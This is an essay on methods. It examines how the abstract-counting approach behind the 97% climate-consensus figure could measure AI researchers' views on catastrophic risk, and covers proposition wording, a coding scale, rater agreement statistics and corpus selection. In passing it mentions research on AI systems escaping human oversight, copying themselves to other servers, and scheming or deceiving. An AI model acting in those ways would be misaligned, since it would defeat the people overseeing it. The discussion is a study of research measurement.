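# What coding the AI research literature for positions on catastrophic risk would find

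## How counting paper abstracts measured agreement on climate change

Researchers have measured how much climate scientists agree by sorting thousands of paper abstracts into those that endorse human-caused warming, those that reject it and those that take no position. No published study seems to have done all of this for the claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk, meaning that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Any estimate of what such a study would find has to come from studies that each did part of the work.

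In abstract coding, people read the abstracts of many papers, called the corpus, and assign each paper to a fixed category by its stance on one claim. The exact wording of that claim is the proposition. A no-position paper is one whose coded text neither endorses the proposition, nor rejects it, nor calls it uncertain. The endorsement rate is the share of papers that endorse the proposition after no-position papers are excluded. In AI research, a safety paper is mainly about preventing harm from AI systems, though the cutoff varies between studies and affects their counts. A capabilities paper is meant to improve or explain how AI systems perform and has no safety aim.

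The climate counts were a response to the gap between scientists' agreement on climate change and the public's awareness of it. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes made a first count in 2004. She read 928 abstracts on global climate change and found none that disagreed with the position of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2007 the IPCC concluded that human greenhouse gas emissions had very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century. In a 2012 Pew poll, 57% of Americans either denied that scientists agree about human-caused warming or did not know it.

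### The 2013 count, step by step

Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, expanded the exercise more than tenfold. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that answers arguments against mainstream climate science, did the work. In March 2012 the team searched the Web of Science, a database of academic journals, for articles from 1991 to 2011 on the topics "global warming" or "global climate change", and found 12,465 papers. They removed 186 that were not peer reviewed, 288 that were not about climate and 47 without an abstract, which left 11,944 papers from 1,980 journals.

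Coders then placed each abstract on a seven-level scale. It separates explicit statements from implied ones, and statements that quantify the human contribution from those that don't. The team later published the number of abstracts at each level in *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014).

| Level | Content of the abstract | Abstracts |
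|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explicit statement that humans are the main cause of recent warming | 64 |
| 2 | Explicit statement that humans are causing warming, with no figure for how much | 922 |
| 3 | Implied endorsement, such as an assumption that greenhouse gas emissions cause warming | 2,910 |
| 4a | No mention of the cause of warming | 7,930 |
| 4b | Statement that the human role is uncertain | 40 (estimate) |
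| 5 | Implication that humans have had a minimal effect | 54 |
| 6 | Explicit rejection or minimising of the human role, with no figure | 15 |
| 7 | Explicit statement that humans cause less than half of the warming | 9 |

Three quarters of the endorsements were implied (level 3). An abstract that called soil carbon storage "important for mitigating global climate change" qualified, since storing carbon would reduce warming only if carbon emissions caused it. Without a category for implied positions, the study would have counted fewer than a thousand endorsements.

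The web system assigned abstracts at random and showed raters only the title and abstract, hiding author names, affiliations, journal and date. Two people rated each abstract. Twenty-four volunteers took part, but twelve of them did 97.4% of the ratings, close to 2,000 each. The two raters initially disagreed on the level of endorsement in 33% of cases. They could then compare ratings anonymously and defend or change their own, which reduced disagreement to 16%. A third person settled the remaining disagreements.

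The coders at first used level 4 both for abstracts that took no position on the cause of climate change and for abstracts that described the cause as uncertain. To separate the two groups, the team rechecked a random 1,000 of the 7,970 level 4 abstracts. They found five that expressed uncertainty and scaled that up to an estimated 40.

With E for papers that endorse the proposition, R for papers that reject it and U for papers that call it uncertain, the endorsement rate is

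E / (E + R + U) = 3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 3,896 / 4,014 = 97.1%.

This fraction excludes the other 7,930 abstracts, 66.4% of the corpus. The endorsements make up 32.6% of all 11,944 abstracts.

The raters' disagreement rate of one in three had little effect on the measured consensus, though it would be damaging in a more divided field. Most of the disputes were over whether an abstract implied endorsement or took no position, and such errors barely change the consensus rate when rejections are rare. Moving 500 abstracts from endorsement to no position lowers the rate only to 96.6%, while moving 500 from no position to rejection lowers it to 86.3%. According to the 2014 reply, settling the raters' disagreements removed 281 endorsements and 32 rejections, which raised the rate from 96.6% to 97.1%.

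The raters accepted human-caused warming, and Cook and colleagues acknowledged that this could have biased them towards endorsement. They also thought scientific caution might have biased the raters the other way, towards "no position". To find out which way the ratings leaned, they asked the people who had written the papers.

### Authors rate their own papers

The team emailed 8,547 authors and invited them to rate their own work on the same scale, this time judging the whole paper. About 14% replied. After the same exclusions as before, the team had self-ratings for 2,142 papers from 1,189 authors.

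Judging by abstracts alone, coders rated 62.5% of these papers "no position" or "uncertain", while the papers' authors rated 35.5% that way. Authors rated 1,342 papers as endorsing human-caused warming and 39 as rejecting it, so 97.2% of the papers with a position endorsed it. More than half of the papers whose abstracts took no position did endorse the claim according to their authors, so the coders had, if anything, undercounted endorsements.

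The self-ratings are the most informative part of the study, because abstracts alone can't distinguish an author who accepts a claim from one who has no view of it. But authors who answer an email about global warming may differ from the 86% who don't. The economist Richard Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, pointed out that the self-rated papers were not representative of the full set, and that authors and coders gave different levels to 63% of them. A quarter differed by more than one level. The abstract ratings are therefore a poor guide to any single paper, but they are much more reliable in aggregate, because few of the differences were between endorsement and rejection. According to the 2014 reply, authors rated 1.4% of the papers that coders had marked as endorsements as rejections. If the self-ratings held for the whole corpus,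 about 7,600 papers would take a position and 96.7% of those would endorse the consensus, according to the same reply.

### The dispute over papers that take no position

Most abstracts took no position on the cause of warming, and Cook and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the question was settled. They took the idea from Oreskes, who argued in a 2007 book chapter, *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, that scientists mostly write about what is still in dispute and leave out what everybody accepts. Abstracts are also short, and a sentence on the cause of warming takes up room needed for results. If they were right, the share of abstracts with no position should rise as agreement grows, and it rose by about 0.9 percentage points a year over the two decades.

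Subject matter also partly explains why so many abstracts took no position. Based on Tol's counts by topic, about 78% of abstracts on the impacts of climate change took no position, against 43% of those on mitigation (cutting emissions or removing carbon from the air). An abstract can hardly describe a plan for cutting emissions without implying that emissions matter, but it can easily describe what warmer water does to a fish population without mentioning why the water is warmer.

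Critics objected to excluding papers that stated no position. *Climate Consensus and 'Misinformation'* (Legates, Soon and colleagues, 2015) put the true figure at 0.3%. It counted as endorsements only papers that explicitly said humans caused most of the warming since 1950. The coders had marked 64 abstracts that way. Legates and colleagues accepted 41 of them and divided that number by all 11,944 abstracts. Christopher Monckton, a co-author, defended the large denominator in *The 0.3% "Consensus"*, arguing that it is unscientific to assume that scientists believe "what they have neither said nor written".

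The 0.3% results from two changes, a stricter proposition and a denominator that includes silent papers. The stricter proposition has some merit, because levels 2 and 3 require only that humans are causing warming, while the IPCC claims they are causing most of it. Skeptical Science applied the same formula to only the abstracts that quantified the human share, and found that 65 of 75, or 87%, endorsed the IPCC's claim. (The published totals for levels 1 and 7 add up to 73.) Among self-rated papers, 228 of 237 did, or 96%. Seventy-five abstracts is a small sample, but 87% is far from 0.3%. The rest of the drop comes from adding thousands of papers on other questions to the denominator, as Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014) replied in *24 Critical Errors in Tol (2014)*. They added that the 97% had only ever described papers that state a position. Many people left out this qualification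 when they repeated the number.

Tol returned to the point in *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016). The blog HotWhopper (2016), which defended the original study, quotes the comment as giving 33% to 63% if no-position papers are included. Those figures match the shares of all abstracts and all self-rated papers, respectively, that endorsed the consensus. The arithmetic is right, but calling the result a consensus rate is misleading because it treats papers that don't address the question as if they had declined to endorse the consensus. Bart Verheggen, a climate researcher whose survey Tol had cited, replied with a hypothetical comparison, which Skeptical Science's *Scientists Respond To Tol's Misrepresentation Of Their Consensus Research* reprints. If "of all biology papers, only 0.5% take an affirmative position on evolution", it would not follow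 that biologists doubt evolution.

Some of the original team then tried a real case, which Andy Skuce describes in *New publication* (2017). They coded 331 abstracts from two geology journals for their position on plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates. An uncritical mention of subduction or sea-floor spreading counted as implied endorsement. They found 95 implied endorsements, no explicit ones and no rejections. The other 236 abstracts (71%) took no position. For this theory, which practically every geologist accepts, the formula gives 100% agreement, Tol's denominator gives 29%, and the rule that Legates and colleagues used gives zero.

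The plate tectonics comparison shows that silence in an abstract doesn't have to mean doubt, but it doesn't establish that silence means agreement. The team chose plate tectonics because everyone already knew that the field accepted it. Most abstracts would also be silent in a field whose members had never thought about the claim. For climate change, the self-ratings provide the missing evidence, at least for the authors who replied. A study of AI papers would need its own evidence of what silence means.

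The opposite error is to count neutral abstracts as agreement. The geologist James Powell argued that every abstract without an explicit rejection should count as an endorsement, which pushes agreement above 99%. Skuce objected that this assumes the agreement it is meant to measure and misses the implied rejections, which outnumbered the explicit ones by 54 to 24. He thought that most researchers who wrote no-position abstracts probably did accept human-caused warming, "but not all of them". *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021) nevertheless reported its result as a share of all publications, based on four sceptical papers in a sample of 3,000. Depending on how neutral papers were counted, reported agreement has ranged from a third in one analysis to more than 99% in another.

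### What made the percentage interpretable

The 97% could stand for agreement among scientists because climate research met certain conditions, though to varying degrees. One condition is that the papers' own evidence bears on the proposition, and Tol's best criticism was that much of it didn't. Most of the abstracts that took a position were about impacts or mitigation, and an expert on carbon taxes who mentions man-made warming is repeating a premise. When Tol separated the groups, the endorsement rate was 99.4% for impacts and mitigation and 92.8% for papers on methods and past climates. (He left out the uncertain papers, which puts his overall rate at 98.0%.) The 92.8% rests on only 807 abstracts, but it is better evidence of agreement, because many of those researchers were working with measurements and models that could have counted against the claim. Tol also offered a lower overall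 estimate of 91%. He assumed that the remaining rating errors would be distributed in much the same way at every level, which moved about 300 no-position papers into rejection. Cook and colleagues replied that when the actual corrections moved no-position abstracts to endorsement or rejection, 98% went to endorsement. Tol disputed the measurement, but he saw "very little reason to doubt that the consensus is indeed correct".

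The corpus also has to cover the same subject as the proposition. A search for "global warming" returns papers on global warming, and the cause of warming is at least a related question for all of them. Tol found that dropping the word "global" from "global climate change" raised the yield from about 13,500 papers to more than 53,000, with a different mix of disciplines. He could not say which way the narrower search biased the result.

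If people enter a field because they already believe the proposition, their agreement partly reflects who joined. A person can become an oceanographer or study ice cores without any opinion on what is warming the planet, which is another reason to give weight to the 92.8%. Tol suspected self-selection among those who study climate impacts and policy, and the same suspicion applies to people who work on AI safety.

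Finally, critics have to publish in the sources the coders search. A field whose critics wrote only books and blog posts would score close to 100% agreement, however many critics there were. In climate science, some critics did publish in the literature. The database that contained the endorsements also contained 78 rejecting abstracts, and Tol's 2016 comment appeared in *Environmental Research Letters*, the journal that had published the 97% figure. But Tol thought that papers on impacts or policy were less likely to be accepted if they denied that warming was real or man-made, and that young and obscure journals, which the Web of Science covers less well, were more open to unorthodox work. Both would keep some rejections out of the corpus.

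## The claim to be coded and the rules for coding it

The climate coders worked with a claim about how much of the recorded warming humans had caused. An author could answer with a share, and the IPCC's word "most" made half an obvious threshold. The claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk is a forecast, so there is no measured effect to divide among causes. An author's view of it is a probability, which depends on the period considered and on what governments and developers do in the meantime.

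An abstract leaves its author little room to explain how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. An author who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 70% can both write that AI "could" cause a catastrophe, and a coder who sees only that sentence has to code them the same way.

The nearest climate equivalent would be the claim that warming will be disastrous, which the 2013 study didn't code for. Cook and colleagues accused Legates and colleagues of wrongly attributing a "catastrophist definition" to them. But the study sometimes mixed the question of whether warming will be disastrous with the question of whether humans cause it. One of the codebook's examples of an explicit rejection was an abstract that reported "little support for the catastrophic view of the greenhouse effect". Someone could write that while believing that humans cause all of the warming.

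People can also overstate a claim when they repeat it. *How we discovered the 97% scientific consensus on man-made global warming* (MarkR, 2013), by a member of the climate team, summed up the result as "97 per cent said that recent warming is mostly man made", but nearly all the endorsements supported only the weaker claim that humans are causing warming. A summary of AI papers could similarly misreport acceptance that disaster is possible as a prediction that it will happen.

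### Five versions of the claim

The propositions below run roughly from weak to strong.

| Short name | Proposition |
|---|---|
| Possibility | Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. |
| Seriousness | The risk of a catastrophe from AI is large enough to justify work now to reduce it. |
| Priority | Reducing the risk that AI will cause human extinction should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. |
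| One in ten | There is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. |
| Likelihood | AI will probably cause a catastrophe unless developers or governments change course. |

The priority claim paraphrases a sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published in May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

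A researcher who thinks a catastrophe is conceivable but still too remote to work on usefully can accept the possibility claim and reject the seriousness claim. Someone who wants a few laboratories to study loss of control, but considers AI far less dangerous than pandemics, would accept the seriousness claim and reject the priority claim. A biologist who fears that AI will help someone design a deadly virus, but doesn't expect the virus to kill everyone, might also reject the priority claim, because the 2023 statement mentions only extinction.

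The priority claim doesn't require a high probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, enough for some people to rank AI with nuclear war even though they reject the one-in-ten claim. Someone who puts the risk at 20% even if nothing changes accepts the one-in-ten claim but rejects the likelihood claim.

The order doesn't always hold, so coders can't always infer a paper's position on a claim from its position on a stronger one. Suppose an author expects a 60% chance of catastrophe if nobody changes course, but is 95% sure that governments will act in time and thinks the danger will be negligible if they do. The overall risk is about 3% (0.05 × 60%), so this author accepts the likelihood claim and rejects the one-in-ten claim. Another author may put the risk at 30% and still reject the priority claim, because they think a global effort would fail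 or would give governments too much power.

The choice of proposition also largely determines the result. To reject the possibility claim, an author has to write that an AI catastrophe is impossible, and few scientists would say that about any future event. Agreement would therefore be close to 100% and would reveal very little. The one-in-ten claim could understate concern, because a strict coder would have to record "no position" for a paper that expresses grave concern but gives no number.

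The seriousness claim is the best candidate for coding because authors can easily take either side of it in print, by giving it as the reason for their work or by calling the worry a distraction. Its drawback, which the climate raters never faced, is that it combines an estimate with a value judgement. Two authors who both put the risk at 1% can disagree about whether that justifies any work.

### A codebook for the seriousness claim

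Adapted to the seriousness claim, the seven climate levels could look like this:

| Level | Rule for the coder |
|---|---|
| 1 | The abstract gives a probability of catastrophe and treats it as high enough to justify action. |
| 2 | The abstract explicitly calls the risk serious, or calls for work to reduce it, without a probability. |
| 3 | The abstract implies that the risk is serious, because the work would have little point otherwise. |
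| 4a | The abstract doesn't mention catastrophe, or only reports what other people think about it. |
| 4b | The abstract describes the seriousness of the risk as unknown. |
| 5 | The abstract implies that the risk is too small to matter, for example by assuming that people will always be able to switch AI systems off. |
| 6 | The abstract explicitly dismisses the risk or opposes work on it, without a probability. |
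| 7 | The abstract gives a probability of catastrophe and treats it as too low to justify action. |

The codebook should also cover catastrophes that people cause with the help of AI, or the study would exclude papers on AI-designed pathogens. A probability given on its own should go under 4a, because 2% alarms some readers and reassures others. A finding about current models shouldn't count as a position on future ones unless the authors draw that conclusion.

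Level 5, implied rejection, is the hardest to apply to AI. The causes of warming add up to a fixed total, so an abstract that attributes most of the warming to the sun implies that humans caused little of it. The harms of AI have no such total, so evidence that hiring software discriminates against women doesn't change the probability of extinction. An AI study would therefore find few implied rejections, while almost any safety paper might be coded as an implied endorsement. Most rejections in the climate study were implied, and a scale that misses these while still counting implied endorsements will overstate the endorsement rate.

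The climate scale also has no level for conditional positions, such as the view that AI is a serious danger only if armies let it control weapons. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics and includes a category for these positions. It used a language model to sort each paper's stance on a given risk into four types: endorsing the risk as serious, qualifying it by accepting it under certain conditions, contesting it as overstated or misframed, or describing it without taking a position. An AI codebook could borrow "qualify" as a separate level. Otherwise, coders would have to divide conditional statements between endorsement and uncertainty.

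No set of written rules covers every abstract. The climate team discussed a few examples during training and amended some criteria after rating had begun, and Tol objected that the raters weren't independent. Cook and colleagues replied that the discussions were meant to train the raters and clarify the categories, and that the ratings were otherwise independent. A team coding AI papers would probably need more discussion, and could guard against the same objection by practising on papers outside the corpus.

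### Where careful coders would disagree

The sentences in this table are all invented. Each code is one a careful reader could defend if its sentence were the only relevant one in the abstract.

| Invented sentence | Defensible codes | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "As models grow more capable, aligning them becomes critical." | 3 or 4a | Whether "critical" refers to catastrophe or to ordinary reliability |
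| "Our defence cuts the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 60% to 4%." | 4a, perhaps 3 | Whether blocking harmful requests implies a fear of mass harm |
| "We locate the parts of a language model that perform addition." | 4a | None |
| "Losing control of advanced AI could be irreversible, and research to prevent it is urgent." | 2 | None |
| "Talk of extinction distracts from the harm that AI already does to workers." | 6 or 4a | Whether a complaint about attention is also a judgement about risk |
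| "Some experts fear that AI will escape human control. We test whether current models can copy themselves to another server." | 3 or 4a | Whether testing for a feared ability implies sharing the fear |
| "We find that current models give novices little help in making biological weapons." | 4a, perhaps 5 | Whether the result applies to later models |

The sentence about alignment is the most troublesome, because safety papers could easily open with a similar one. One coder will choose level 3, reasoning that growing capability makes alignment critical only if capable, misaligned systems are dangerous. Another will choose 4a, pointing out that companies also align chatbots to follow instructions and stay polite, and that this too becomes more important as an assistant grows more capable and gains users. The word "alignment" can also refer to lining up images, which is partly why *Whose Safety?*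 (Silva 2026), a study of safety and ethics papers at ten conferences, used a language model instead of a keyword search.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The request may be for nerve gas or for an insulting poem, and the invented sentence doesn't specify which. A coder who had just read five papers about nerve gas might well choose level 3. The addition sentence comes from interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and is easy to code as it stands. It would be much harder to code if the authors added that their method "is a step towards detecting deception in advanced systems".

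The complaint about extinction talk is probably a rejection of the seriousness claim, since its author wants less effort to go into the problem. But it would count as no position on the possibility claim, because the author may think the danger is real and merely gets too much attention. Critics of this kind could therefore be counted as rejections or left out of the count, depending on which claim the researchers choose before they read any abstracts.

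### Implied endorsement

Most of these disputes concern the boundary between levels 3 and 4a, as most disputes among the climate raters did. The climate team had a good reason to include implied endorsements. MarkR argued that scientists who treat a claim as true in their work have already judged the evidence for it. His example was a study of hot days in Japanese cities that anticipates warming from greenhouse gases. The study doesn't measure what causes warming but assumes that greenhouse gases do.

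The self-ratings supported him. Coders put 18 of the self-rated papers, less than 1%, at the strongest level of endorsement, while the authors put about 10% there.

The argument for counting assumptions doesn't apply well to AI. A forecast of hot days uses greenhouse warming as an input, but a jailbreak defence uses no estimate of catastrophe and works equally well whatever its inventors think about extinction. Developers would want one even if chatbots could do nothing worse than embarrass them.

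Even a paper written to prevent a catastrophe is evidence only that its authors accept the seriousness claim, not that they accept the one-in-ten claim or the likelihood claim. People insure houses that they don't expect to burn down, and a researcher who puts the risk at 1% can sensibly spend a career reducing it. A study of either of the last two claims could therefore make almost no use of level 3.

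Coders could make level 3 stricter by asking whether the work would still make sense to someone who rejects the proposition. Storing carbon in soil, the climate codebook's example, would not. A method for "keeping control of systems more intelligent than their overseers" would make little sense to someone who thinks the danger isn't worth any work, so it belongs in level 3. A jailbreak defence and the invented sentence about alignment would still make sense to that person, so both go under 4a. The rule doesn't settle every case, because a sceptic might test whether models can copy themselves in order to show that the fear is unfounded.

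How the climate study treated implied positions hardly affected its result. Without them, there are 986 explicit endorsements and 24 explicit rejections, or 98% agreement excluding uncertain abstracts. An AI count could depend far more on this choice. For example, a corpus might have 20 explicit endorsements, 5 explicit rejections and 400 abstracts whose only relevant sentence resembles the one about alignment. If coders put those 400 under "no position", the endorsement rate is 20 out of 25, or 80%. If they put them under level 3, the rate is 420 out of 425, or 99%, and mostly reflects how they read one stock phrase.

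Counting authors instead of papers would reduce the dependence on single sentences. The climate team also did this, counting scientists as endorsing if they had at least one endorsing paper and no rejecting ones. MarkR gives the example of Kevin Trenberth, a climate scientist with 14 papers in the corpus. Seven endorsed human-caused warming and seven took no position, so the team counted Trenberth as endorsing it. Under the same rule, one essay on AI risk could determine how a researcher with fifty technical papers is counted. That seems reasonable for measuring what people believe, but it would give more weight to researchers who write essays.

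### How well people and language models agree

A codebook is only useful if different coders reach similar results with it. The simplest test is raw agreement, the share of papers to which two coders give the same label. It looks good whenever one label is very common, because two coders who hardly read the papers would still match most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

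Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Close reading doesn't guarantee that coders will agree. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the main framing sections of 100 highly cited papers sentence by sentence and marked which of 75 values, such as novelty or efficiency, each sentence promoted. Two people annotated 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time, but a version of kappa for the values in each paper was only 0.45. Agreement was higher on questions with a few fixed answers, at 0.60 for how well a paper justified itself by a social need and 0.79 for how far it discussed possible harm. Only two of the 100 papers mentioned possible harm at all, so the 0.79 is limited evidence of reliability.

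Language models produced a very similar pattern. Silva used one model to judge whether each paper treated safety or ethics as a side note, a goal equal to others or the main goal. A model from another company then recoded a sample of 454 papers. The two models agreed on 85% of papers about whether safety or ethics was at least an equal goal, with a kappa of 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61). These figures imply that chance alone would have given about 72% agreement, mainly because 77% of the papers that reached this stage were coded as having safety or ethics as at least an equal goal. The models' agreement was therefore about 13 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 28.

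Silva also reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79, a measure that is more stable when one label dominates. Where the two models disagreed on this label, a human reader sided with the main model in 29 of 34 cases. This offers some reassurance about the main model, but the reader checked only disagreements and so would have missed papers that both models got wrong.

Kappa is more useful than AC1 for a count of positions on catastrophic risk. Suppose two coders each find 30 endorsements among 1,000 abstracts, but only 15 of these are the same papers. They disagree on 30 abstracts, so their raw agreement is 97%, and AC1 is about 0.97. Kappa is 0.48, which better reflects that each coder would reject half of the other's endorsements. The endorsement rate leaves out silent papers, so agreement about them shouldn't hide disagreement about the rest.

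A rare label can still be reliable if coders only have to check what the text contains. In Silva's study, the models reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether an abstract named Black communities, which very few did. They reached 0.70 on whether it mentioned any harm to people or social groups. The 0.46 was for judging how much a concern mattered to the authors, which is closer to what level 3 requires. In an AI study, the coding of explicit endorsements and rejections would therefore probably be fairly reliable and the coding of implied ones less so, and the study should report them separately.

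Differences between codebooks can matter more than differences between coders. Silva compared the results with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition of safety. Of 1,882 papers they had labelled as safety, Silva's main model gave only 27% the same label. Silva's two models, which shared a codebook, agreed on whether to keep a paper as either safety or ethics 98% of the time.

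Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score papers from 1 to 4 on engagement, meaning how far a paper from one field dealt with the other field's positions, and on integration, meaning how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They also scored 272 of the papers themselves. Agreement between their scores and the model's, measured by kappa, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores when they found the reasons justified. Kappa rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

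The revised labels may well be more accurate, because a model reading a whole paper can point to a passage that a person missed. But only the labels that disagreed with the model's were reconsidered, so the scores could move almost only towards the model's. The study describes the check as independent, but that is true only of the first pair of figures, which are the better guide to how a person and a model would agree if neither saw the other's reasoning.

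Neither pair of figures covers positions on risk. A different model assigned the codes for endorsing, qualifying, contesting and describing, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they didn't compare those codes with an independent judgement. These codes are the closest to what a study of catastrophic risk would need, but their reliability is not yet known.

Older doubts about automatic coding now carry somewhat less weight. Birhane and colleagues found that it missed values that authors expressed subtly, but they tested simple classifiers that only registered which words a sentence contained. These were good at detecting the value of accuracy, which authors tend to mention by name, but bad at detecting most other values. Current language models can take context into account, and the recent studies used models chosen at least partly for their low cost, so stronger ones might do better.

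Relevance to catastrophic risk may be hard to judge, even for language models. One study classified every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. The researchers wanted to score the safety papers for relevance to existential risk, but decided against it because they found language models poor at the task. They noted that human judgements also sometimes contradicted each other. They gave no figures, so this is weak evidence about any particular model. But the contradictions among people suggest that part of the difficulty lies in the question itself, and a better model wouldn't remove that part.

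## Which papers to count, and how few of them concern safety

The climate coders built their corpus by searching a database for two phrases. "Global warming" worked well as a search term because people who doubted that humans were to blame used it too. AI research has no equally neutral phrase. A search for "artificial intelligence" returns papers on tumour detection and warehouse robots, while a search for "existential risk" returns mostly papers by people who already think the risk deserves attention. Researchers have assembled collections ranging from 80 papers to about 1.8 million, and a count of positions would give a different result in each.

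### All AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a classifier to pick out safety papers from AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The number of safety articles grew by 312% over that period, but the rest of AI research was growing too.

ETO has since published figures for 2019 to 2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. For AI research as a whole, ETO lists 459,932 articles with a Chinese author, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million articles. Safety's share is therefore about 3%. The rise from 2% may be partly due to rounding and to changes in ETO's database.

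To build the classifier, Georgetown staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand, as ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains. They then wrote simple rules for recognising safety papers, many based on keywords, and kept the rules with a precision of at least 74%. They used these rules to label more articles, trained the classifier on those labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in the database. ETO calls the results estimates.

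The definition covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use with few harmful side effects. This includes work on alignment, biased training data, explanations of a model's decisions and resistance to corrupted inputs. The definition usually excludes research agendas and surveys of researchers, and is less likely to include policy papers. It also leaves out papers on harms that AI causes only indirectly; ETO's example is an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government. The definition can therefore include a paper on skewed credit scores but miss an essay on whether humanity will lose control of AI, although the essay is far more likely to take a position on catastrophe.

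If a corpus includes all AI research, nobody can accuse its makers of choosing papers that favour one answer, but it will contain a lot of irrelevant material. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that roughly 10% of English-language AI research concerns medicine. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that computer vision made up 32% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 and robotics another 15%. A random sample of 1,000 articles would include about 30 on safety, even under ETO's generous definition.

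The database also leaves out unpublished research and articles published only in Chinese. Safety articles make up 4.5% of the English-language articles with an American author and 1.5% of those with a Chinese author. If work in Chinese resembles what Chinese researchers publish in English, including it would lower the share of articles about safety. The effect of including it on the balance of positions is unknown.

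### Papers at leading conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, so accepted conference papers are a natural corpus. The study that gave up on scoring papers for existential risk covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the field's leading conferences. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 accepted papers from their titles and abstracts. The safety class includes advanced AI and misalignment, but not truthfulness, reliability and explainability, or ethics and fairness.

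| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |
| All years | 4.2% | 2,328 | 55,794 |

About 91% of the safety papers date from 2024 or later. The climate team could track agreement over two decades, but a study of these conferences would have only 35 safety papers for 2019 and 2020 combined. Such a study would mostly record what authors have written since chatbots became popular.

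Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers. It is followed by training methods for alignment (457), robustness to inputs designed to fool a model (298), red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286), and safeguards (199). These five subfields make up 81% of the safety papers. Work of this kind produces sentences like the invented ones about jailbreak defences and addition, which careful coders would mostly put under "no position".

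Subjects closer to catastrophe are much rarer. The model found 55 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, and 3 on biological risk. The papers most likely to discuss the size of the risk are the 26 on policy and governance and the 8 on strategy and forecasting, a total of 34 out of 55,794.

These conferences accept 20% to 30% of submissions, so the corpus lacks most rejected work. It also omits workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, where much safety research appears, as the study's researchers acknowledge. They found only nine papers on control, which means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it were misaligned. The count is better evidence of how far safety has spread into mainstream machine learning than of what safety researchers work on.

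Silva applied a similarly narrow definition to papers at ten conferences and found that 6.4% met it in 2025, close to the 6.1% in the table. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute HAI, got a different result by searching papers at six conferences for keywords related to "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness, transparency and safety. It found 1,521 papers in 2025, up from 1,278 in 2024. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers.

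The six conferences include ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where the language model found 744 safety papers that year, so the keyword search found fewer papers at twice as many conferences. It also doesn't show the same growth. Responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers at the general AI conferences in 2025, a share Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. Safety may have grown while older topics such as fairness shrank. The keywords may also miss newer safety work that uses different terms, and the size of the gap in 2025 suggests that they miss some.

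### Papers that mention existential risk

Searching for a phrase that describes the danger itself avoids most irrelevant papers. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research literature, for "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk". Their July 2024 search of titles, abstracts and, where available, full texts returned 3,437 documents, which covered every kind of hazard.

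Many of the documents had little to do with the subject. Some used "existential risk" for the threat an illness poses to one person. The team grouped documents that cited the same works and dropped those with almost no references in common with the rest. They then read titles and abstracts and removed whole groups that a majority of them judged irrelevant. The final review covered 1,105 documents, 32% of the original set, in ten clusters that included AI, climate change and pandemics.

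AI was one of the largest subjects. Most documents in the AI cluster examine the dangers of AI, such as systems that escape human oversight or an arms race in which developers cut corners on safety. Others discuss near-term harms or whether digital minds deserve moral consideration. Jehn and colleagues also name three works in the cluster by critics who dispute the arguments for existential risk from AI and would rather focus on dangers such as biotechnology or nuclear weapons.

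A corpus like this would yield far more explicit positions per paper than a conference would, but the search terms favour people who worry about extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and Jehn and colleagues chose "global catastrophic risk" partly because hardly anyone outside the field uses it. People who worry about extinction have a reason to use either phrase, while those who find the idea far-fetched will usually write about something else and enter the corpus only if they argue against it. Measuring agreement in this corpus would be like measuring agreement about climate change only among papers that contain the words "climate catastrophe".

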